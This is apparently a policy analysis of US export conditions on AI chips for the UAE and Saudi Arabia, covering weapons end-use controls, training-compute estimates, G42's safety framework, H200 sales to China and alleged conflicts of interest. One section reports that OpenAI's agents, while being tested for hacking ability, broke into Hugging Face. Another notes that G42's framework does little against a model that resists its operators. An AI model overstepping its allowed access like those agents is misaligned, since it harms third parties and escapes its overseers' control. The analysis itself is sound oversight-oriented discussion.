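US law forbids anyone to use American chips for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons without a licence, and this applies even to the approved entities that can now import chips freely. The public conditions do very little about other harmful uses, such as cyberattacks by criminals. They also don't require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities, report what it does or stop training it. In the Gulf, those safeguards depend mostly on voluntary promises by AI companies.

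### What the weapons controls forbid

BIS's general end-use controls, in part 744 of the US export regulations, depend on what someone does with a chip, so they apply even when the chip's destination doesn't require a licence. BIS confirmed in the Federal Register that approved entities in the UAE must still obey them.

The nuclear control covers all work on nuclear explosives, from research to testing. It also covers nuclear facilities that international inspectors have no right to check, and several kinds of plant that could supply a weapons programme, such as uranium enrichment plants. *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, in the government's online regulations (eCFR), exempts some countries from the control. BIS did not add the UAE to the exempt countries in July.

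BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* applies worldwide and allows no licence exceptions. A company can apply for a licence, but BIS has to refuse it if the chips would make a material contribution to a chemical or biological weapon.

BIS loosened the missile controls for the UAE in July 2026. Saudi Arabia is still in Country Group D:4, so the missile controls for it did not change. The table follows eCFR's *Restrictions on certain rocket systems* and the July rule.

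| Known use of the chips | UAE since July 2026 | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles or drones of any range that would deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Licence required | Licence required |
| Other missiles or drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres | No licence under this control | Licence required |
| Missiles or drones whose range or purpose the supplier cannot determine | No licence under this control | Licence required |

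The Emirati air force could therefore use its chips to train a model that steers a drone to a target 500 kilometres away, as long as the drone carried a conventional warhead. American engineers could help without a licence from BIS, although the State Department's arms regulations might still require one. Whether this use is dangerous depends on one's view of the Emirati armed forces. BIS had just praised their part in a war and evidently did not consider the use dangerous.

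### What a supplier has to know

These controls apply to a company that "knows" about the forbidden use. As in the November rule, being aware of a high probability of that use counts as knowing. Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, explains that the authorities can infer this awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded known facts. A supplier therefore can't protect itself by deliberately avoiding warning signs, such as by refusing to read a worrying email.

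The test works better for centrifuges than for AI chips. Few people buy uranium centrifuges for innocent reasons, so an order is itself a warning sign. The same AI chips may serve both a bank and a weapons designer, and neither may be a customer yet when Nvidia ships them. But the duty continues after delivery, because BIS treats a change of use as a transfer. If G42 learned that it would be using its chips to design a nerve agent, it would need a licence to proceed.

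BIS can also act before anyone "knows" of a weapons use, by notifying a company that it needs a licence for a particular buyer because the risk of such use is unacceptable. The notice can be oral at first, with a written version within two working days. This may be BIS's quickest existing way to respond to a dangerous model in the Gulf. If officials learned that a model in Abu Dhabi could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, they could try to stop new chips from reaching its operator. But someone would first have to tell them about the model, and they would have to argue that the chips might contribute to a biological weapon.

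### The 2025 guidance on training

BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued on 13 May as BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, warned that a company might need a licence if it knew that someone would use chips to train an AI model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning covered companies that supply chips to a data centre, data centres that change how they use chips, and Americans who assist.

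But BIS limited the statement to model training for, or on behalf of, parties headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes a two-step test. A company first asks whether its customer comes from one of those places, which would be a red flag. It then asks whether, given any red flag, it knows that the model is for a weapon or a military-intelligence user.

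An Emirati company that trains a model to design biological weapons for an Emirati client falls outside this guidance. The company presumably still breaches the worldwide biological weapons control, since BIS's reasoning about training should apply to any client. But BIS hasn't confirmed that, and a company under investigation would surely point out that the guidance names only some nationalities. The guidance also concerns training, so it doesn't cover misuse of a finished model.

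### A customer with a dangerous request

Suppose a man in Dubai opens an account with Microsoft and asks an OpenAI model to help him make a pathogen. Nvidia has done nothing wrong, because it couldn't have known about him when it supplied the chips. Under the BIS advice on cloud computing that WilmerHale cites, Microsoft has not exported anything to him.

A separate control on Americans is more useful here because it covers services. The regulation, reprinted in PocketLaw's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, bars them from "support" for chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world, including any service they know may assist such a weapon. If Microsoft's staff saw the man's requests, understood them and let him continue, the company could be in serious legal trouble.

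G42 is not an American company, so this control binds its American employees but not the company itself. US regulations count a company organised under US law as a US person, so the control would also bind G42 if it met BIS's demand to "become" a US company by incorporating in the US. It might not if G42 instead sold most of its shares to Americans. Bringing G42 under the control would be one safety benefit of the US company clause, though BIS didn't mention it.

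Even for Microsoft, the control has a large gap, because it penalises a company that knowingly helps but doesn't require it to monitor requests or build a model that refuses dangerous ones. The man in Dubai will probably say he is a student. An operator without good filters may never notice him, and poor filters alone probably don't amount to wilful blindness. The threat of prosecution may make a company more careful, but it will do little to deter a terrorist.

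The weapons controls also don't cover ordinary cyberattacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed "targeted cyber-disruption" and "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers of advanced AI when it restricted rentals to Chinese companies in November. But neither that rule nor the weapons controls would cover an Emirati criminal who used a model to break into hospital networks. Criminal law would apply to him, although it doesn't require the data centre to look for him.

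These rules also do little to restrict an approved government. In PocketLaw's copy, which lists no amendment after March 2022, the ban on supporting military intelligence covers countries such as China and Russia, but not the UAE. Unless a later amendment has added the UAE, Emirati intelligence officers could use American chips to monitor dissidents without breaching the ban. The 2024 Microsoft–G42 agreement reportedly bans surveillance, but it binds only G42.

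### No test, no report, no limit and no pause

A government that wanted to limit dangerous models could require developers to test models for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents, get permission for training runs above a certain size, and pause if their safeguards fell short. None of the public US conditions on Gulf chips requires any of these steps from Emirati, Saudi or American developers.

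The November rule's limit of 12 million total processing performance (TPP) comes closest to restricting dangerous models. It makes it very hard for a Chinese company to train a frontier model in a Gulf data centre without a licence, but it doesn't limit the same training run by G42, Humain or xAI. The red teaming under the Microsoft–G42 agreement is not known to include tests for dangerous abilities, and the terms of the November 2025 licences are secret.

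Proposals from outside government often leave the same gap. Lawfare counted misuse among the risks of the Gulf deals, but it suggested that Gulf states restrict their investments in Chinese chip and AI companies, replace Chinese cloud services, and invest in American infrastructure. None of these steps would make it harder for a customer in Abu Dhabi to misuse a model.

### How long would a frontier training run take?

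The lack of a limit matters only if Gulf companies have enough chips to exceed one. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain. By Nvidia's specifications, each processor performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. In real training runs, chips lose much of that speed waiting for data, so 40 percent of it is a reasonable assumption.

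The useful speed of the whole cluster is then:

35,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second

A run of 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights, takes:

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.86 million seconds, or about 33 days

The chip figures are uncertain, but the run would take a few weeks under each reading of them. The National Law Review's rough TPP of 54,000 per chip implies 3.4 × 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits, which would cut the run to about 25 days. But TPP reflects whichever type of arithmetic gives the highest score, and these chips are unusually fast at very low precision, so the lower speed is the safer assumption. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two processors. If the Commerce Department was counting modules, G42 could have twice as many processors and finish in under 17 days.

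The first batch of chips approved for G42 would be enough to train a model on a scale that US officials considered worth controlling in January 2025, and so would Humain's first batch. Neither company would have to wait for the half a million chips a year in the draft UAE deal.

The calculation doesn't show that either company will do this. All the chips would have to be installed, connected by a fast network and free of other customers for a month. G42 would also need data, skilled researchers and many smaller experiments before the main run. Some chips would fail during the run.

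It is also a poor guide to how dangerous the model would be. At the same speed, 100 of these chips, fewer than two racks, could complete a run a thousand times smaller in under 12 days. If a developer used that run to train a model on biological data, the result could be more worrying than a huge model that writes advertisements. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore catch general-purpose frontier models much better than small specialised ones, so it would need to be combined with tests of the models.

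### What Gulf developers have promised

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. The 16 included G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre backed by the Abu Dhabi government.

In its policy, published in February 2025, G42 promised safeguards whenever a model approaches a dangerous capability. It also promised a governance board, internal audits and annual external reviews to check that it complies. Two research organisations, METR and SaferAI, helped write the policy.

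The policy sets two thresholds for what a model can do, one for biological weapons and one for offensive cybersecurity. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the biological threshold, which a model crosses if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or helps to design new weapons with much greater potential for damage. None of the US conditions on Gulf chips depends on a model's capabilities in this way. The thresholds are vague enough, though, that two honest testers could disagree about whether a model had crossed one.

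G42's *Frontier AI Safety Framework*, the company's own summary, describes four levels of safeguards against misuse. At the second level, G42 monitors use in real time and filters requests. At the third, it adds adversarial testing and releases the model in phases. Another four levels protect the model's weights, and at the third of these, several people must approve access. METR also found conditions under which G42 would halt the development or deployment of a model. If G42 keeps these promises, they address misuse and theft by anyone.

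Loss of control gets much less attention. G42's announcement said that the thresholds covered "autonomous decision-making risks", but its summary lists autonomous operation only as a possible future addition. METR lists only the biological and cyber threats. The framework therefore offers little protection against a model that resists its operators.

It is also unclear how much of its plan G42 has carried out. It planned to set up governance and basic security in the first six months, expand its safeguards and red teaming over the next six, and then keep improving. On that timetable, the safeguards should have been running by early 2026, and the first annual transparency report should have been due at about the same time. G42's summary and announcement are good evidence of its plans, but they contain no test results or named external reviewer to show that it has carried them out. G42 also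 wrote the framework for its own models, so it may not cover a customer who rents chips to train other models.

METR counted 12 companies with published frontier AI safety policies in December 2025, and G42 was the only one from the Gulf. The Technology Innovation Institute was missing, although it had promised in Seoul to publish a policy. Humain, Saudi Arabia's main AI company, was also missing. It was founded after the Seoul summit, and its country is about to get some of the world's largest data centres.

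### Open models from Abu Dhabi

Emirati developers have also given models away. The Technology Innovation Institute has published the weights of its Falcon models since 2023. In September 2025 G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. Anyone can download these models, and the developers can't then take them back. Users can run them on their own machines and train them further, including to stop them from refusing requests.

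None of these releases comes close to a frontier model. Falcon 180B, the largest of its family, has 180 billion weights, and the institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens (fragments of text). At six operations per weight per token, training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 4 percent of 10^26. The releases benefit researchers and Arabic speakers, and people with bad intentions could already download stronger models elsewhere.

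But the chips approved for G42 could repeat Falcon 180B's training in about 30 hours, so the next open model from Abu Dhabi could be far more capable. No public condition on the chips would stop G42 from publishing that model's weights. Under its own framework, G42 would consider open release only for models with no significant security risks, which is a sensible rule, but G42 would decide whether a model met it.

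### American safety policies abroad

OpenAI doesn't need a separate safety policy to serve a model from Abu Dhabi. It has already tested the model and trained it to refuse some requests, and it can filter conversations as it does in Texas. METR quotes OpenAI's promise not to release a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a "Critical" model, OpenAI also promises safeguards during development. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* has separate sections on misuse and misalignment, so it also covers dangers that don't come from a customer.

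Developers' own safety policies are probably the strongest protection against misuse in the Gulf today, but they vary. Of the eight American companies that the July rule exempts, all but Apple and Oracle have policies on METR's list. xAI's policy covers both malicious use and loss of control, but METR found no conditions in it for halting development. Humain is planning a data centre for xAI in Saudi Arabia. If xAI trained a dangerous model there, its policy might delay the release without stopping the training.

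A developer can also rewrite its policy without asking BIS, and filters don't help if somebody steals the weights. A policy on OpenAI's models doesn't cover a different model that a customer trains on Microsoft's chips.

An incident in July 2026 shows another weakness. While OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities, the agents (models that can carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

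No customer check would have caught this, because OpenAI was using its own models and the July rule names it as an approved entity. If the same thing had happened in Abu Dhabi, the chips would have been where they were supposed to be, with an approved user. OpenAI would not have needed a licence, and no public condition would have required it to tell BIS. Isolating the agents better, monitoring them more closely and having a way to shut them down quickly would have been more useful than any check on who was renting the chips.

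OpenAI did pause part of its training for two weeks afterwards, but that was its own decision.

### What US law asks of the same companies at home

It would be unfair to blame the Gulf conditions for lacking safeguards that American law doesn't impose on American companies. An American company in Texas can buy 35,000 GB300s without an export licence and use them to train a model with 10^26 operations. Congress has not passed a general law requiring the company to test the model first or pause if the results are alarming.

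California requires more under Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. They must explain how they define dangerous capabilities and assess whether a model has them. Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the state.

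The law mainly turns a company's own promise into a legal duty, at least until the company changes the promise. It doesn't set the thresholds or ban a model that crosses them. The reporting duty is also limited. It covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face is not known to have caused either. A separate category covers some models that deceive their developers.

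| Safeguard | Public US conditions on Gulf chips | G42's voluntary framework | California's Senate Bill 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | None | Promised | Large developers must publish their approach and follow it |
| Incident reporting | None for AI safety incidents | Internal handling and an annual public report | Required for critical safety incidents |
| Limit on training runs | Only for companies from Macau or D:5 countries | None | None |
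| Pause if safeguards fall short | None | Promised | Only if the developer's own framework promises it |

The duties apply to the developer, so OpenAI would presumably have to meet them even for a model it trained in Abu Dhabi. It's much less clear whether California could enforce them against G42, which might not count as a covered developer anyway.

One argument for asking more of Gulf companies than of American ones is that an outside check would add more in the UAE. American prosecutors can search an office in San Francisco, and employees there can talk to journalists or Congress at less personal risk than employees in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati government could fairly reply that it has accepted conditions that no American developer faces at home, and that a dangerous model is just as dangerous in the United States.

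The US could avoid most of that dispute by setting the same requirements in both places. If BIS required G42 and Humain to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, its rules would roughly match what California already requires of OpenAI. G42 has already written a framework, so it would mainly have to prove that it follows it. Humain would have to write one from scratch, and BIS could make that a condition of Humain's next chip licence.

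## Does keeping chips from China itself reduce frontier AI risk?

Keeping advanced chips from China probably reduces frontier AI risk somewhat, because Chinese companies have a harder time training the most capable models without them. How much it helps depends on whether American developers use their lead to be careful, and no published condition on Gulf chips requires them to. The Trump administration has also weakened the argument by approving the sale of hundreds of thousands of AI chips to companies in China itself.

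### The argument that stopping diversion is a safety measure

Someone who worries about catastrophic AI could support the anti-diversion rules without caring which country wins. The argument goes like this:

1. Training a frontier model takes a great many advanced chips.
2. Denying those chips to China slows Chinese developers.
3. With fewer developers at the frontier, or a longer American lead, the leading companies have more time to test models and fix problems.
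4. So conditions that keep Gulf chips from reaching China are safety conditions.

BIS has come close to saying that keeping chips from China reduces frontier AI risk. Its December 2024 controls aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. A month later, in the AI Diffusion Rule, which Anthropic supported, BIS argued that a slower spread of powerful models would give people time to develop safeguards.

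Keeping chips from China could reduce frontier AI risk by leaving fewer companies able to train frontier models. As a made-up example, suppose six companies can train them, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe with one. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 6 percent. If three of the six are Chinese and can't get the chips, it falls to about 3 percent. On these assumptions, stopping chips in Dubai from reaching China reduces frontier AI risk, whatever the reason for stopping them. But the calculation also assumes that the other three companies take no more risks than before.

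### Does a frontier model need that many chips?

The largest general-purpose models need many chips. Even with the 35,000 GB300s approved for G42, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about a month, and a developer needs more chips for experiments and for serving customers. Demand from China also suggests this. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies sought US permission to ship 3.4 million Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips there, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). They are unlikely to have asked for millions if a few thousand were enough, though they may have asked for more than they needed because they expected BIS to cut the numbers.

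DeepSeek is the usual counterexample. The company said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links between chips. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the Diffusion Rule's threshold, yet V3 scored close to the best American models of the time in DeepSeek's own tests.

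Good engineering can replace a lot of chips. But American companies can copy published techniques and use them on far larger clusters, so they keep much of their advantage. As methods improve, developers need fewer chips to reach a given capability, so denying chips to China is more likely to delay a dangerous capability there than to prevent it.

### Has denial slowed Chinese developers?

Keeping chips from Chinese companies has probably limited what they could build, though nobody can observe what they would have built with free access. BIS approved only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips that Alibaba sought, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. BIS also refused ByteDance and Alibaba's applications for more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to HeadTopics' German-language article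 *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026).

China has also obtained AI computing power despite the controls. Smugglers may have supplied about a third of its total by the end of 2025, and Chinese companies could rent chips abroad. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it created a gap that allowed Chinese companies to buy advanced chips for sites outside China, and it closed the gap only a year later, through guidance, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. It is unclear how many chips Chinese companies bought in that year. The gap was smaller in the Gulf, because BIS still required licences there.

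Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. If he was right, the United States slows Chinese AI now but strengthens China's chip industry later. But Beijing has restricted imports of H200s to push its technology companies towards domestic processors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). A government willing to hold back its own AI developers to help its chipmakers would probably have supported those chipmakers even without American controls.

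### The decision to sell H200s to China

President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, put this into effect. For buyers in China and Macau, it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and a limit on memory speed. The H200 and the MI325X fall below both limits.

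An exporter has to certify that the sale won't delay orders from American customers, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. The buyer has to screen remote users. An independent American laboratory has to check how fast samples of the chips run, but nobody has to test the models that the buyer trains on the chips.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the sales to China would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). This is nearly the opposite of the argument for denying China chips. BIS was trying to keep China behind the United States while selling it useful chips, and its 50 percent cap on those sales rises whenever American customers buy more.

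The House Foreign Affairs Committee later disclosed that the administration had approved 879,000 chips by May 2026. The table shows how long four buyers would need for a training run of 10^26 operations if all their chips were H200s running at 40 percent of full speed. At full speed, an H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

| Company | Chips approved | Time for a run of 10^26 operations |
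|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 20 days |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 39 days |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 68 days |
| BYD | 4,000 | 2 years |
| G42, for comparison | 35,000 GB300s | 33 days |

The committee did not say which chips each company would receive, so the times are approximate. Even so, BIS approved more training power for Tencent than it did for G42 in November 2025. If all 879,000 chips had arrived, they would have added more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

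Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30 percent of the chips were for companies that the Pentagon links to China's military, Outlook India reported. But Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were not on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved their chips, according to Business Today. Tencent was on the list and accounts for about 17 percent of the total.

Far fewer chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of H200s and related products for the quarter to 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, but gave no public reason.

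Financial Express reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, which would come to only $4,000 per chip, far below the usual price. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. With that many chips, a training run of 10^26 operations would take almost ten months.

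For now, Chinese companies remain short of American chips, partly because of their own government. Washington or Beijing could change that quickly. If all the approved chips arrived, stopping a single rack from leaving Abu Dhabi would matter little to frontier AI risk, because the chips approved for Tencent alone equal about 600 such racks in total processing performance (TPP).

Under the January rule, BIS would consider an application to send H200s to Alibaba in Hangzhou on its merits, but would presume denial for an Alibaba site in Abu Dhabi. This difference makes little sense as a way to limit dangerous training, because an outsider is more likely to detect a dangerous run in the UAE, where American companies operate some of the data centres.

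### A lead helps only if developers spend it on safety

If the best American developer is nine months ahead of the best Chinese one, it could spend six months testing a new model and still release it first. But if another American company is only one month behind, six months of testing would let that company release first. Keeping chips from China lengthens the developer's lead over Chinese companies, but not its lead over American ones. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, all approved entities in the UAE, compete with each other.

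This is the most serious objection to treating the denial of chips to China as a safety measure. The US government could answer it by requiring all American developers to meet the same safety standard before releasing a model, so that none would lose ground by being careful. Without such a rule, each company decides for itself. OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face attack shows that a company can slow down while competing, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's lead over China made the pause possible.

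Rivalry may also push both countries to develop AI faster. If China's leaders believe the US is trying to hold back their AI industry, they have a reason to spend more on chips and to tell developers that they will lose if they delay. American companies can then cite Chinese progress as a reason to avoid safety rules. It's hard to say how much chip controls add to this, because the two countries would compete without them.

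Cutting Chinese companies off from foreign data centres could also make their work harder to monitor. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy favoured stopping Chinese customers from training advanced models on exported chips, but thought it useful to keep them dependent on foreign cloud services. An American operator might notice a customer running tens of thousands of chips on one job for a month. If the customer did the same in China, outsiders might learn about it only when the model was released.

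A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen is as dangerous in Texas as in Shanghai. Supporters of keeping chips from China can reasonably reply that institutions matter more than nationality, since American developers face California's safety law and a fairly free press. But this makes the safety case depend on American rules that are still limited. It also gives little reason for confidence in G42 or Humain, which operate largely beyond the reach of that law and a free press.

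### New clusters in the Gulf

If the world is safer with fewer frontier developers, helping Gulf companies become frontier developers makes it more dangerous, even if no chip reaches China. In rough estimates from May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought tens of thousands of chips over two to three years would be a manageable risk if the aim was to keep frontier development in the United States. They thought more than about 400,000 H100 equivalents in two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on track to build frontier-scale data centres, and more than a million for one company by 2027 might be enough for the world's largest training cluster.

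The 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 equal about 90,000 to 120,000 H100s, depending on the type of arithmetic, and Humain's approval was the same size. The two approvals together were well below 400,000. But the draft UAE deal would have given G42 more than a million, and since July G42 has been able to import chips without a licence or a published ceiling.

Chips alone won't make G42 a rival to OpenAI. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy pointed out that many countries buying AI chips are short of skilled researchers. If OpenAI and Microsoft use most of the chips in Abu Dhabi, the number of frontier developers may not change. But there would be more places where someone, including the host state, could steal a model.

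So supporters of the Gulf deals can't easily argue that having fewer developers reduces risk. They have to argue that Gulf data centres strengthen an American lead and that American companies will use that lead well.

### Who wants what

Trump administration officials mostly want other countries to build on American technology. David Sacks made that case for the Gulf, and Kessler extended it to China. Jacob Helberg of the State Department told a House committee in February 2026 that the UAE was "an incredibly important partner" and mentioned its $1.4 trillion investment pledge. According to Combs, he said that worries about dealings with Beijing applied to the "vast majority of US partners", including Canada. On this view, dependence on American chips gives Washington influence over how customers behave. This position is coherent on diversion and trade, but it doesn't rest on the safety argument,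 because it favours more chips in more countries.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, then both at the Carnegie Endowment, would accept Gulf deals on stronger terms. They suggested giving large shipments to joint ventures between American companies or to subsidiaries of large American companies. They also wanted limits on Gulf investment in Chinese AI and semiconductors, and raised the possibility of asking both countries to end joint military exercises with China. They doubted the huge investment pledges were worth much, because such totals often include projects already under way.

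McGuire, now at the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, focuses on China itself. He told Combs it was hard to see how the Commerce Department could approve H200 sales to companies with ties to Chinese security services while American companies were short of computing power.

Democrats in Congress have led the opposition to the UAE deal. According to Common Dreams' *Warren Leads Charge to Undo $500 Billion Secret Deal* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren called on the Senate in February 2026 to condemn the chip sales and urge Trump to reverse them, in a resolution backed by Chris Van Hollen, Andy Kim and Elissa Slotkin. The article reports that her speech was about China's access to the technology and Trump's personal profits. She and other senators had raised the danger of bioweapons in May 2025.

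Some Republicans are more concerned about direct sales to China. HeadTopics reported that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee and published the H200 approvals, introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block AI chip exports to China.

Emirati companies and officials present themselves as partners who have already proved their loyalty. In a statement to EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026), G42 stressed its "substantial ties to the United States", citing its partnerships, American shareholders and US-based entities. Becoming an American company would be a major concession. EnterpriseAM observed that it would damage the idea that a Gulf company, outside the two AI superpowers, could be a major actor at the frontier.

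The Saudi position seems similar, though the main evidence is that Humain's Tareq Amin treated US approval as a formality. Officials in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi could see further conditions as distrust of a country that has rejected Huawei and invested heavily in the United States. That record is relevant to whether the Gulf states will pass chips to China, but it is little evidence of whether their companies can secure model weights or recognise a dangerous model.

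### Why the conditions concentrate on diversion

Export-control law is part of the explanation. The statute behind BIS's rules authorises it to regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of items, as BIS noted in the Federal Register. That easily covers a chip crossing a border, but not a developer's decision to skip a safety test. Yet BIS used the same statute in 2025 to tie chip access to the secure storage of model weights, and in January 2026 it required applications for H200 sales to China to list the buyer's physical security measures. The law therefore can't explain why BIS now publicly asks more about security from a Chinese buyer of H200s than from G42, which needs no application.

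An inspector can count racks, and a laboratory can measure a chip's speed, but experts don't agree on how to test whether a model is dangerous. Officials understandably prefer conditions they can check, which helps explain why they don't ask for capability tests. The same difficulty doesn't apply to the security of model weights, which an outside assessor could have checked under the Diffusion Rule.

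Washington also had bargaining power at first. In May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought it probably had more leverage then than it would for years. The administration used much of that leverage to obtain investment. The UAE's position has since improved because US military bases there became more important once the war with Iran began, as EnterpriseAM noted.

Commercial interest pushed in the same direction. Microsoft and Nvidia lobbied against the stricter Biden-era rules, according to Combs. The US government takes a 25 percent cut of revenue from the H200 sales, Business Today reported. Limits on training runs might reduce chip sales, whereas a requirement to count chips costs the seller little.

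The war explains why the UAE gained its new status in July 2026, but not the focus on China, which was already clear in the Microsoft–G42 agreement two years earlier, under a different president.

I find habit and political pressure a more convincing explanation for the rules' focus on China than any of these. BIS built its chip controls in 2022 to hold back China's armed forces, and most members of Congress who have criticised the Gulf deals have asked first whether China would get the chips. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS issued its remote-access rule in November amid worldwide attention to diversion and predictions of intense oversight by Congress.

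### MGX and the Trump family's stablecoin

In one sentence of its July 2026 rule in the Federal Register, BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, the Emirati investment fund, for semiconductors and servers bound for the UAE. It did not explain why it singled out the fund. MGX is still not an approved entity, so these chips need licences, and BIS can attach conditions to those licences.

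MGX had earlier invested $2 billion in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and paid with USD1, according to the CNBC report *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, issues USD1, which is a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of one dollar. A stablecoin company typically earns money by investing the dollars customers pay for its tokens. At an assumed interest rate of 4 percent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year as long as the tokens stayed in circulation.

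Sheikh Tahnoon's side reportedly bought a 49 percent stake in World Liberty for $500 million. Reports differ on the buyer. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) names Aryam Investment 1, an investment vehicle that Tahnoon backs, while a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Senate Democrats seek probe of reported UAE stake*, names G42. If Reuters is correct, a company that now receives American chips without a licence bought nearly half of a Trump family business. According to Common Dreams, Warren said that initial payments of $187 million and $31 million were reportedly directed to companies linked to the families of Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff.

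Trump's financial disclosure for 2025 showed more than $1.4 billion in income from his family's cryptocurrency ventures. His companies received nearly $800 million from World Liberty, an amount shared with family members, according to IBTimes UK.

This money allegedly influenced chip policy. Warren called the July decision "corrupt" and wanted Howard Lutnick and Kessler to testify about it. World Liberty's spokesman called claims of a link to chip policy "100% false" and said that neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in the $500 million transaction. The White House denied any conflict of interest. CNBC found no evidence in the rule that the UAE's dealings with World Liberty had influenced the Commerce Department, though a published rule would be unlikely to contain such evidence.

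The order of events is consistent with influence but doesn't prove it. The World Liberty stake was Emirati, but Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same number of chips as the UAE's G42 on the same day in November 2025, so the stake doesn't explain those approvals well. The sentence about MGX is harder to explain. Fighting alongside the United States could justify better treatment for the UAE as a country, but BIS has not said why it justified a promise to one investment fund.

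Other inquiries could produce better evidence. The Straits Times reported that Warren and Kim asked the Treasury in February 2026 whether the government committee that screens foreign investments had reviewed the stake. In October a shareholder in Circle, another cryptocurrency company, sued Trump and World Liberty, alleging that the Emirati investment and the MGX transaction violated the Constitution's ban on certain payments from foreign governments. Circle said it had not authorised the lawsuit. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, said in November that subpoenas and depositions could reveal more about the World Liberty deal.
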